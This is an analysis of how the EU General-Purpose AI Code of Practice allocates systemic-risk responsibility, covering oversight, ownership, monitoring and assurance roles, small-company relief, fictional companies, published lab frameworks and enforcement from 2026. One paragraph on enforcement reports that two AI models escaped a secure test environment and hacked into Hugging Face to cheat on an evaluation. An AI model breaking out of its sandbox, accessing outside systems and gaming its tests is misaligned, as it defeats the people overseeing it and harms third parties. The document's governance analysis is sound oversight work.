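The signatory then allocates the roles across the five levels, "as suitable for the Signatories' governance structure and organisational complexity". The Code does not define "suitable", but the phrase limits the reasons a company can give. A developer with a single research team needs fewer layers of managers than one with twelve. A tight release schedule and the salary of a good risk officer are unrelated to structure or complexity, so they are poor reasons to leave a role half-filled.

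Finally, the Code presumes that a signatory has fulfilled the Measure if it adopts the listed arrangements for all four roles. Adopting them for only three does not trigger the presumption. A company that departs from the list may still comply, but it cannot rely on the presumption. If the list were mandatory, every large company would need the same kind of committee, risk executive and auditors, and the words "as suitable" would be pointless.

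Following the list does not guarantee compliance either. The Code does not explain what evidence would defeat the presumption, but a company whose risk committee has never met has not really given it the job of oversight. Signatories must also adopt the listed arrangements "as appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". This is better read as requiring arrangements strong enough for the risks than as permission to trim them when the risks seem modest. The same sentence requires signatories to adhere to "all" of the arrangements, and an appropriate arrangement has to be suitable and necessary for dealing with the risk. A provider whose model could help someone build a biological weapon might therefore need more than one auditor and a committee that meets twice a year.

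### Justifying a different arrangement

Under the glossary, appropriate measures can be best practices, the state of the art, or more innovative methods that go beyond it. "Best practice" means whatever providers of these models accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The standard therefore depends partly on what a company's competitors do. If most large providers appoint a risk executive who stays out of research, a provider without one will find its choice harder to defend.

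Recital (a) sets a higher standard, under which appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Nobody can be very sure what the state of the art is in dividing responsibility, because little research has tested whether the three lines reduce risk. Still, the recital makes it difficult to defend an arrangement just because it is common.

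Other recitals also help a company that wants to do things differently. Under recital (c), the effort spent on assessing and mitigating risk should be proportionate to the risk. A developer whose model barely exceeds the Act's threshold and is well behind the frontier can justify a lighter structure than the developer of the most capable model on the market. The Code handles a company's wealth and size separately.

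Under Recital (f), if a provider can demonstrate that an alternative method achieves "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" more efficiently, that method should count as advancing the state of the art. This is much easier to demonstrate for a technical safeguard than for a management structure. A company can test two filters against the same attacks, but it cannot compare two boards under identical conditions. It would have to use indirect evidence, such as how often outside evaluators found a danger that its own staff had missed, or whether warnings from risk staff had changed any releases.

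Recital (d) also allows signatories to rely on international standards as far as they cover the chapter's provisions. A company can therefore still use the ISO standards that the drafters removed from the presumption after March to support its case, but following one is no longer enough on its own.

Measure 10.1 requires the company to keep track of its key decisions and its justification for any best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method it relies on to adhere to the chapter. The company may leave these records scattered and compile them only when the AI Office asks for them, but it must already have its reasons by then.

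Under Measure 1.1, the Framework must describe and justify the company's criteria for acceptable risk, but it only has to describe how the company allocates responsibility. The AI Office could read in a Framework that the head of safety also runs a research division, and might have to ask the company why.

### Assurance without auditors

The Code seems inconsistent on internal audit. A company includes assurance providers among its levels only "if available", yet a larger company needs an internal audit function "or equivalent" to qualify for the presumption.

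"Available" could mean that the company already has an auditor or that it could get one. The first meaning rewards a company for never having hired auditors. Under the second, the word would have almost no effect on internal audit, since any large company can set up an audit department. The first meaning is still probably right, despite its unwelcome result, because the drafters wrote a test of the second kind only for external evaluators. A company may do without those evaluators if an early search fails.

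The definition of assurance limits providers' choice. The words "as appropriate" qualify only external assurance, so every signatory needs some internal assurance. A company without an audit department could give the work to a director who has not been overseeing the risk processes, or to finance and security staff who had no part in building or testing the model.

On this reading, the two passages are compatible. Internal audit is not compulsory, but a large provider that has neither internal audit nor an equivalent loses the presumption and must justify its substitute. A young developer that has just reached 800 employees could reasonably explain that it is still recruiting a head of audit and that one of its directors is reviewing the risk processes in the meantime, with help from an outside firm. A company with 10,000 employees and a well-staffed finance department would struggle to justify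 the lack of internal audit by its structure or complexity.

### Relief for smaller companies

The Code has simpler arrangements for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-cap enterprises (SMCs) but does not define either term. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council added definitions to the AI Act that refer to two Commission recommendations. An SME employs fewer than 250 people and has an annual turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet total of up to €43 million.

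SMCs are the next size up. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025) requires fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million. According to a paper from the Council of the European Union, a company can meet a balance sheet limit of €129 million instead of the turnover limit. The Council's *Omnibus IV* (2026) contains higher limits of 1,000 employees, €200 million in turnover and €172 million in balance sheet total, but that compromise text concerns other laws, such as those on data protection and batteries.

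A company is too big on financial grounds only if it exceeds both the turnover and balance sheet limits, according to the recommendation's recitals, which Europalov's *Kommisjonsrekommandasjon (EU) 2025/1099 av 21. mai 2025 om definisjonen av små midcap-bedrifter* (2025) reproduces. An AI developer with 600 employees, €40 million in sales and €3 billion from investors could therefore be an SMC. The balance sheet alternative is easy to overlook, and ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), a guide from a trade association that had pushed for the Act to cover SMCs, mentions only staff and turnover.

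Venture capital does not necessarily disqualify such a developer. The recitals exclude investment funds from the calculation if they keep separate accounts and plan from the start to sell their stake. But a holding of 25% or more by an ordinary company can count against the developer, so a laboratory partly owned by a technology giant may not qualify. The recommendation treats staff numbers as the main criterion. A furniture maker's workforce grows with its output, but a few hundred people with enough chips can train a very capable model.

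Measure 8.1 simplifies three of the four roles.

| Role | Larger signatory | SME or SMC |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific committee of the supervisory function, or independent bodies | Primarily one member of the supervisory function |
| Ownership | Executives who run the relevant business, with operational managers below them | No relief |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, who conducts risk assessments and may not run core business | At least one executive |
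| Assurance | A head of audit or similar, with an audit function or equivalent, and external assurance as appropriate | The supervisory function periodically assesses the risk processes |

Small companies need no relief from the ownership requirement, because every company already has someone who decides what to build, and making that person responsible for the risks adds almost no burden. The Code also expects their owners to assign narrower responsibilities to operational managers, which may involve only two or three people.

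The text leaves some doubt about whether a small company's executive for support and monitoring may also run research. The sentence for small companies follows the ban on combining the roles and does not explicitly lift it. The drafters probably meant to lift it, because larger companies also need only one such executive, and the separate sentence would give small companies hardly any relief if the ban still applied. The sentence also omits the words about conducting risk assessments, so a small company can apparently give that work to someone else.

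The relief for assurance changes the most, because the board of a small company assesses risk processes that it, or one of its members, also oversees. The directors have to notice for themselves what their oversight has missed, whereas auditors can tell them in a larger company.

This relief applies only to the presumption. Small companies must still define the four roles and adopt the listed arrangements "as appropriate for the systemic risks". Recital (h) calls for simpler compliance to reflect a company's size and capacity, while recital (c) bases proportionality only on the risk. These two approaches are in tension because a small developer's model can be as dangerous as a large developer's.

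Other parts of the Code set tighter limits on the allowances for small companies. They may give less detail in their Model Reports, but only "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints" (Zacherl's edition). They can ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation, but their size does not exempt them from it. Measure 8.1 has no such test of need, so the developer with €3 billion could use the simpler arrangements without having to show that it cannot afford an auditor.

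How many companies will benefit depends on the Act's threshold. According to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, the drafters assumed that the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. The statement also cites estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years. Soder and Prović (2025) point out in *From Code to Compliance* that about 33 models exceeded it when the Code came out. The relief will matter little in practice if the Commission keeps the group small, but otherwise many of the newcomers may well be companies with a few hundred employees.

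### Three companies

Tarn has 1,500 employees, too many to qualify for the relief, but all four of its roles match the list. It has not yet hired an outside auditor, so it should record why it considers internal assurance enough for now. If the AI Office questions the structure, Tarn can cite the list without having to argue that its arrangements are the best available.

The presumption would not help Tarn with the problems of time and computing power that its auditors found in August, because those fall outside Measure 8.1. Tarn can also lose the presumption. Suppose the chief risk officer resigns in November and the head of research takes over until a successor arrives in February. Tarn would no longer meet the listed conditions, so it would have to update its Framework, send the new version to the AI Office and be ready to explain the overlap between the two roles. Tarn could avoid this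 by appointing a temporary replacement from the legal department and giving that person a seat among the top executives.

Velmar, another fictional company, has 4,000 employees in Munich. Its head of safety conducts the risk assessments and runs a research division of 90 people. The division developed a training method that makes models refuse harmful requests more reliably. The method also turned out to make models better at long tasks, and Velmar now uses it in every new model.

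Velmar loses the presumption, even though its other three roles match the list, because its safety research is core business that may produce systemic risk. The division's method makes every new model more capable, so it is clearly part of the business. Velmar might plausibly argue otherwise if the division only studied finished models, though the Code gives "research" as an example of core business without distinguishing between kinds.

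Velmar may still comply. It has defined all four roles, so compliance depends on whether it has allocated them suitably. In its first memo, Velmar argues that the head of safety is the best-qualified person and that nobody wants to split the department. The board's risk committee sends the memo back because these are reasons of convenience.

In the second version, a deputy from outside the research division leads the assessment of every model that uses the division's method and can report directly to the committee. An outside laboratory repeats the most important tests. The head's bonus no longer depends on releases, and Velmar promises to separate the jobs if the laboratory finds a serious danger that Velmar's team missed. The file also contains the options the committee rejected.

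This arrangement is defensible but weaker than separation, because the deputy's career still depends on the head of safety. The AI Office would probably ask why Velmar did not move the division to the head of research. Velmar needs a good answer, since the move would take little effort and bring back the presumption.

Quill, the third company, develops models in Tallinn. It has 400 employees, a turnover of €30 million and a balance sheet total of €700 million after a large funding round. It has too many employees to be an SME but qualifies as an SMC. Its board has five members: the two founders, who are executives, and three non-executive directors. Two of the non-executives represent investors, and the third, a former aviation safety inspector, oversees systemic risk.

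One founder, the chief technology officer, owns the risks and has made the managers of research and product responsible for parts of them. The other founder, the chief operating officer, handles support and monitoring and also runs the product team. The relief probably allows this combination. Quill could apparently have named the chief technology officer for both roles, since each needs only one executive. But that founder would then monitor their own decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the Measure's purpose.

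Every July, the chief operating officer writes the assessment of the Framework and the three non-executives approve it. One of the three is the inspector, who judges processes they have overseen all year, based on a document by an executive who helps run those processes. The other two are people whose funds would lose money if a release were delayed.

This may be a fair compromise for a model of modest capability. But if tests show that Quill's next model gives real help with making pathogens, the arrangement would hardly be appropriate for the risk. Quill should then pay for an outside review of its processes, which it can certainly afford, even though the relief does not mention one.

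If Quill grows past 750 employees, it will need a board committee (or another independent body), a risk executive who does not run products, and an auditor, even if its models are no more dangerous than they were the year before. Otherwise, it will have to justify doing without them. The European Parliament and Council extended relief in the Act to SMCs partly because growing companies suddenly faced the rules for large ones. With the Code's extension to SMCs, companies still face that sudden increase in requirements, but at a larger size.

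### Flexible or firm roles?

Hardly anyone has argued publicly about the presumption in Measure 8.1, but several organisations have taken positions on how much freedom the Code should leave. When Anthropic announced its intention to sign, it presented the Code as an example of how "flexible safety standards" can preserve innovation. It was commenting on the Code as a whole, and as a company that would have to follow it. ACT (2024) took a similar line for small companies in its response to the first draft, asking for clearly defined proportionality measures for SMEs and ready-made templates. This was a request for lighter rules more than vaguer ones, since a company without a legal department may prefer a short list of requirements to broad discretion.

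The lack of evidence for any one structure is a good argument for flexibility. Nobody has shown that a board committee works better than a council of specialists, or that a chief audit executive finds more problems than a capable outside team. A fixed structure could commit every developer to an arrangement borrowed from banks, where it has often disappointed. Soder and Prović explain that rules that are too specific become obsolete, while vague ones leave companies unsure what compliance means. Measure 8.1 handles this quite well by combining a broad duty with a specific list, so companies that want certainty can follow the list and others can try something else.

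ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that contributed to the drafting, praised the commitments on internal governance but objected that the Code leaves too much to providers. Its main complaint is that companies decide for themselves which systemic risks are acceptable. This leads to an argument for firmer roles, because if a company may set its own criteria for acceptable risk, it matters a lot whether the people who apply them are independent of the people who want to release the model. ALLAI's complaint does not directly concern who reports to whom, however, and ALLAI does not discuss the presumption.

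Firm rules are also easier to enforce. An official can check in an afternoon whether the chief risk officer runs a research division. Deciding whether Velmar's deputy, laboratory and bonus rules make up for the overlap takes expertise and probably several rounds of questions. The AI Office could manage this for the 5 to 15 providers the drafters had in mind. With several dozen, it would have to choose which departures to examine, and companies with weak justifications might reasonably expect to escape notice. The drafters saw this capacity problem and recommended that the Commission's AI safety unit grow to 100 staff.

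The case for letting providers choose their own titles, committees and departments is convincing, because nobody knows what works best. The case is much weaker for letting them choose whether to separate the people who build a model from the people who judge it. The conflict of interest is obvious, and a company with thousands of employees can nearly always find a second executive. The Code could require this separation for larger providers and leave the rest of the list optional.

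A smaller change would require companies to explain their choices earlier. Many corporate governance codes for listed companies let a company depart from a recommendation if it publishes its reasons, a rule known as "comply or explain". Under Measure 8.1, a signatory has to justify a departure only if the AI Office asks. If signatories had to include their reasons in the Framework, the AI Office would receive them within five business days of the Framework's approval. Velmar would then have had to write its second memo before anyone complained about the first.

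## From signature to enforcement, August 2025 to December 2026

Companies have had to fill the four roles since August 2025. On 1 August, a day before the duties began to apply to new models, the European Commission named about 26 initial signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026, the Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter.

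### Signatories and holdouts

Most of these companies will probably never need a risk committee for Commitment 8, because they have no models with systemic risk. The Commission's list does not show which signatories have such models, but it includes OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which developed the four models that CSET counted above the threshold in July 2025.

The main exception is Meta, whose Llama 3.1 model had passed the threshold in 2024. According to TechInformed, Meta stayed out of the entire Code. It had called the Code too restrictive and said Europe was heading "down the wrong path". xAI rejected the other two chapters as "overreach". The first list contained no Chinese companies, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were still missing in September 2026.

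xAI's choice suggests that the four roles were not what put it off. It accepted the chapter with the board committees and auditors, and turned down the ones on documentation and copyright.

Meta can still argue that it meets Article 55 with a structure of its own, but GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that the Code also informs how the Commission assesses the alternatives non-signatories choose. If Meta put one executive in charge of both research and risk assessments, the AI Office would probably ask why, as it might ask a signatory that departs from the listed arrangements. Unlike Meta, however, a signatory has promised to describe its structure in a Framework and to have its reasons ready.

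### What three published frameworks describe

The AI Office receives each signatory's unredacted Framework, but everyone else has to rely on what companies publish. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, their public safety frameworks were OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, and version 2 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025. All three are older than the final Code, and companies revise such documents often. They are therefore better evidence of the arrangements the companies already had when they signed than of how the companies have interpreted Measure 8.1 since.

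| Role | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee on safety and security can review decisions, and the board can reverse them | The board approves changes to the policy, in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No board committee named |
| Ownership | The chief executive, or a delegate, makes the final decision on release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve releases | No executive named; company councils approve the response to a dangerous capability |
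| Support and monitoring | A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations | The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees how the company carries out the policy | A council on AGI safety periodically reviews how the company applies the framework |
| Assurance | No auditor named | An outside review of procedural compliance about once a year, plus internal reviews | No auditor named |

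OpenAI's document separates three of the roles quite clearly. The advisory group examines test results and safeguards, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the board's committee can demand information about the decision. The advisory group has no veto, and the company's leadership appoints its members and chair. Because the members owe their posts to the people they advise, they are in much the same position as the bank analyst who gives way to the lender.

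Anthropic's policy gives more responsibility to one person. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases together with the chief executive, oversees the policy, receives reports of non-compliance and notifies the board of them. The Code divides these tasks between two roles, the owner and the executive for support and monitoring. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. His appointment resembles the arrangement at the fictional Velmar, where the head of safety also ran a research division. Whether it departs from the arrangements listed in the Code depends on how much core research the chief science officer is responsible for, which can't be determined from the job title alone.

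Google DeepMind's framework assigns tasks to councils and names no individual. A council can bring together people who understand the model, its users and the law. But a council also makes it harder to tell who was supposed to act, which was the British Parliamentary Commission's complaint about banks.

Assurance is again the weakest role. Only Anthropic's policy describes something close to it, a third-party review of whether the company kept its main procedural commitments. The review excludes substantive outcomes, so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic ran every required test without judging whether the tests were any good. Still, few AI companies had offered even a procedural audit.

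A company's public framework may omit a role that exists in the company or name a committee that rarely meets. Alphabet, for example, had internal auditors well before Google DeepMind wrote a framework that didn't mention them. Companies can also explain their practices in other documents. On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) covered OpenAI's own account of how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code.

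### A template and a taskforce

A company that would rather not start from its old framework can borrow from METR's example framework. On 18 November, METR replaced the August 2025 version with a longer one that also covers SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The new summary lists the functions "from oversight and ownership through support and assurance", while the August summary mentioned only a clear allocation of responsibilities. The new version treats readiness for serious incidents as part of risk responsibility, in line with the Code's description of ownership, and adds reports on the risks of models that a company uses internally.

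The example shows how much work support and monitoring can involve. The hypothetical developer runs light tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model doubles, and before it gives new teams access to the model or gives the model new tools. It repeats the full risk assessment of its most capable model at least every six months, with a few exceptions. The chief risk officer of such a company would be busy long before and after a release, and would need more than two assistants.

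METR marks which passages come from the Code's rules on the content of a Framework, which come from Californian law, and which it added for other reasons. Most passages on processes for Commitments 7 to 10 are in the last group. This is consistent with Measure 1.1, which does not require a Framework to state the budget, staff or bonuses of the people responsible for systemic risk. A company's Framework may therefore not mention the evaluators' computing power even if they have some.

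METR also strengthened its warning. In August it wrote that the example did not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. In November it added that it did not believe the example was state-of-the-art or that it reduced risks to acceptable levels. Commitment 1 requires a state-of-the-art Framework, so if METR is right, a company that copied the text and filled in the blanks would not meet the commitment.

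Signatories can also work out a common reading of the Code in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The European Commission says the taskforce is meant to help companies apply the Code coherently. A document called the Vademecum contains its rules of procedure and lists its members. The Commission's page does not cover what the taskforce discussed in 2026, or whether it discussed Commitment 8.

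The taskforce could have considerable influence on the four roles, because the Code defines best practice by what providers of these models accept, and many of those providers are members. If they agreed, for example, that an "equivalent" to internal audit must be independent of the executives, a company whose equivalent was not independent would find that much harder to defend. They could just as easily agree on a weaker standard, though the AI Office, as chair, is well placed to resist that.

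### The powers that began in August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could talk to providers about their structures but could not compel them to answer. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents under Article 91, evaluate models itself under Article 92, and request corrective measures under Article 93 (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026).

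Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million, while the limit for any company with a turnover below €500 million is €15 million. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a provider can be fined just for refusing an information request. Under Article 101 of the Act, it can also be fined for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

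This makes Article 91 the most useful power for Commitment 8. Suppose the AI Office asks Velmar who approved its last release, whether the deputy disagreed, and what the risk committee saw. Velmar can't refuse to answer on the ground that Article 55 doesn't mention deputies or committees. If it leaves the deputy's objection out of the file, it risks a fine for the omission even if its structure was defensible.

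Forcing a company to change its structure is harder. Article 93, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but its wording on compliance does not include Article 55. For systemic risk, the Commission can request mitigation measures once an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Code's glossary classes Commitment 8 as a governance mitigation, so the AI Office could argue that separating two jobs is such a measure. It would first need to evaluate the model and find a serious problem, because an organisation chart alone would not justify the request.

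A provider can settle a case more easily during a structured dialogue with the Commission by offering commitments to reduce a systemic risk, which the Commission can then make binding. Velmar might offer to move its research division to the head of research in return for an end to the case. The Commission can also fine a provider for breaching Article 55 itself. The Code has no penalties of its own, but under Article 101 the Commission takes commitments made in a code of practice into account when it sets a fine.

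CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a Commission FAQ according to which the AI Office has relied mainly on technical compliance dialogues with companies since 2025. The Office expected these dialogues to intensify after August 2026, and it expected to use its formal powers when dialogue was not enough. Starting with dialogue is reasonable for questions about internal roles, because a company can often correct an overlap of jobs in a few weeks, but the public can see little of what happens in these dialogues.

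The AI Office also has few people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible has 36 staff. The Code's drafters had recommended 100 for the Commission's AI safety unit. If there are 5 to 15 providers, as the drafters expected, there would be between two and seven staff for each, and they have to evaluate models and follow up incidents as well as read Frameworks.

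In July, shortly before the new powers arrived, two of OpenAI's models had escaped from a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation, as Stan reports. An incident like this does not fit neatly into the four roles. If a risk assessment itself causes the incident, the chief risk officer's team has become a source of risk, and somebody else needs to check how it runs its tests. At a company organised this way, internal auditors are the obvious candidates.

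### The first information requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, discusses them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each request was headed "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them less simple than the heading suggested. Mätzler read them as a sign that the Office now expected providers to have checked whether their models counted as general-purpose or systemic-risk models, drafted the documentation, appointed a representative, and signed the Code or found another way to comply.

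Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The freely available part of Mätzler's article does not specify whether any of these concerned governance, including the four roles. The AI Office might not have needed to ask signatories who holds each role, since they should have described this in their Frameworks. It would be more useful to ask whether the arrangement works, for instance by asking when a risk officer last delayed a release.

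Mätzler also mentions a complaint tool, a channel for companies that build on the models, a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and a tool for whistleblowers. The safety chapter's drafters had asked for a dedicated whistleblowing channel. An evaluator who believes that the head of research rewrote a test report can now tell the AI Office directly. Without such tips, an office of this size would have to rely mostly on the company for information about its internal disputes.

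Martino Lena thinks that even with full access, the AI Office will miss the choices that safety depends on, such as what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. Providers make these choices by their own criteria, and in Lena's view nobody compels them to disclose the choices as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

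The complaint is somewhat overstated for signatories, because they must provide the AI Office with a Model Report and records of key decisions. But the Code does not require the Model Report to name the person who decided that nine days of testing were enough. A taxonomy of choices would be more useful if companies recorded which of the four roles made each choice.

GovAI identifies a similar gap in a single area, biological risk. It found limited visibility into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to emerging findings, both before and after release. Escalation works only if the four roles connect, so that an evaluator's finding reaches the chief risk officer, the owner and perhaps the board. GovAI offers nine recommendations to make biological risk assessments more comprehensive, comparable and useful to regulators.

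Other proposals would put officials or testers closer to the work. Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies, according to Martino Lena, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. An official who sat near the evaluators would notice a cancelled test sooner than one who reads a report months later. However, a company with a regulator in the building may start to treat the regulator as its own line of defence, as British banks illustrate.

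### The Commission's report on Commitment 8

On 28 October 2026, the Publications Office of the EU published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on Commitment 8. The catalogue entry lists its only author as the European Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, which includes the AI Office.

The report has little legal standing. Its abstract describes it as answering a research question about how Commitment 8 should be interpreted and what providers should prioritise when implementing it. The abstract does not describe the report as official guidance or a Commission decision. Providers will still want to read it closely because it comes from the department that supervises them.

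The abstract sets out three tasks. The report first carries out a legal analysis of Measure 8.1 and, in less depth, of Measures 8.2 and 8.3, using three common methods of interpretation:

- literal, based on the ordinary meaning of the words;
- systematic, based on the surrounding text and related law;
- teleological, based on the purpose of a term or a law.

It also considers general principles of EU law, above all proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should be read so that it has practical effect. The report then notes how the three Measures reflect best practices from other safety-critical industries. Finally, it uses both analyses to make recommendations, with implementation priorities for each Measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. The abstract does not list the priorities or the checklist items.

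The report explains that it concentrates on Measure 8.1 because the need for clarification is greatest there. The supervising department published it fifteen months after the Code and almost three months after enforcement began. Companies that settled their structures in 2025 did so without this analysis, so it would be harsh to treat an honest misreading from that period as bad faith.

### What outsiders can learn about the roles

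Outsiders, unlike the AI Office, cannot demand a company's records. Two hypothetical cases, a shelved model and a disputed dismissal, show how little outsiders could learn about the four roles from public statements.

Suppose a signatory cancels a model's release a few weeks before the planned date. The company's head of safety explains publicly that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend.

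Outsiders could learn from this that the company tested the model before release, that the results were bad, and that bad results could stop a product that already had a release date. This is the purpose of the support and monitoring role. The head of safety also explained the decision in public, which suggests that the person has some standing in the company.

But several structures could have produced the same outcome. The head of safety may have had the power to block the release. The chief executive may have made the decision after hearing advice, as OpenAI's framework of April 2025 provided, or a board committee may have insisted. A head of safety with that power could block later releases too, while a chief executive who took advice this time might not do so again. Outsiders could not tell from the announcement who had made the decision, or whether an auditor had checked the tests.

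It would also be unclear whether the decision was related to the Code. A company's own standards for alignment may be stricter than its criteria for acceptable systemic risk, or may measure something else. A model can be too unreliable to sell and still not pose a risk on the scale the Act describes.

Outsiders also tend to hear about the warnings that stopped a release. If a risk officer objects and the risk owner releases the model anyway, the public sees an ordinary product launch. A shelved model is therefore weak evidence of how often warnings prevail in a company.

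The AI Office might know more, though perhaps not from the Model Report, which is due only by the time a model is released. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that a model can fall under the Act even if the company never releases it publicly. The Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, support a broad view. They treat a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run and count later versions built from that run as the same model. If the shelved model came from the same run as a model already on the market, the company's duty to assess systemic risk would have covered it too, and the AI Office could ask for the records of the decision to shelve it.

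A personnel dispute would be even harder for outsiders to judge. A signatory might dismiss several safety researchers, saying they broke its confidentiality rules. The researchers might reply that talking to an outside evaluator was part of their job, and that the company is punishing them for disagreeing about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A developer has good reasons to control who receives details of an unreleased model or a security weakness, and a researcher can have a legitimate reason to talk to an evaluator and still send the wrong file. An outsider can't tell from the public statements what the researchers shared or whether they had permission.

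Measure 8.3's example on retaliation concerns people who give information to the authorities, so it would not cover a researcher who raised a concern with a private evaluator such as METR. A researcher who took the same concern to the AI Office would have a stronger claim to protection.

To assess the dismissals as a matter of governance, an outsider would need to know who ran the investigation and who that person reported to. If the managers whose decisions the researchers had criticised also judged the researchers' conduct, the company had a conflict of interest, whatever the researchers did. The finding would be more credible if a head of internal audit had examined the case and reported to the board's committee. It would also help to know whether the researchers worked in the department that assesses models, since their colleagues there might hesitate to contact an evaluator. The AI Office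 could request all of this under Article 91, at least as far as it bears on the duties in Article 55, but the public could only compare two statements.

### Auditors by December: the American demands

Some of the same roles appear in a US accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interprets it as a decision to stay with self-regulation.

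Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to meet January deadlines for internal control standards and board reviews. Reuters adds that they have agreed to form internal safety teams by the end of December. The safety teams correspond roughly to support and monitoring in the Code, the outside auditors to assurance, and the board reviews to oversight.

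The companies that accepted these terms are not quite the same as those that signed the European Code. Meta rejected the Code but joined the American accord, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly wrote the draft (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign.

| Company | Safety chapter of the EU Code | US accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
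| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Signed, without the other two chapters | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed | Did not sign |
| Meta, Nvidia | Not among the signatories | Signed |

Meta's position suggests that its objection to the Code was not to auditors or board oversight as such. It may have accepted them in the US because the accord is shorter and no regulator enforces it.

The accord is firmer on outside auditors than the Code, which requires external assurance only "as appropriate" and sets no date. The White House says the auditors will "monitor model safety", which could mean testing models, examining how companies make decisions about them, or both. If they only test models, the companies will simply have added more evaluators, and their boards will still have nobody outside management to tell them whether the risk process works.

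Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. It is the first US state to require them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.
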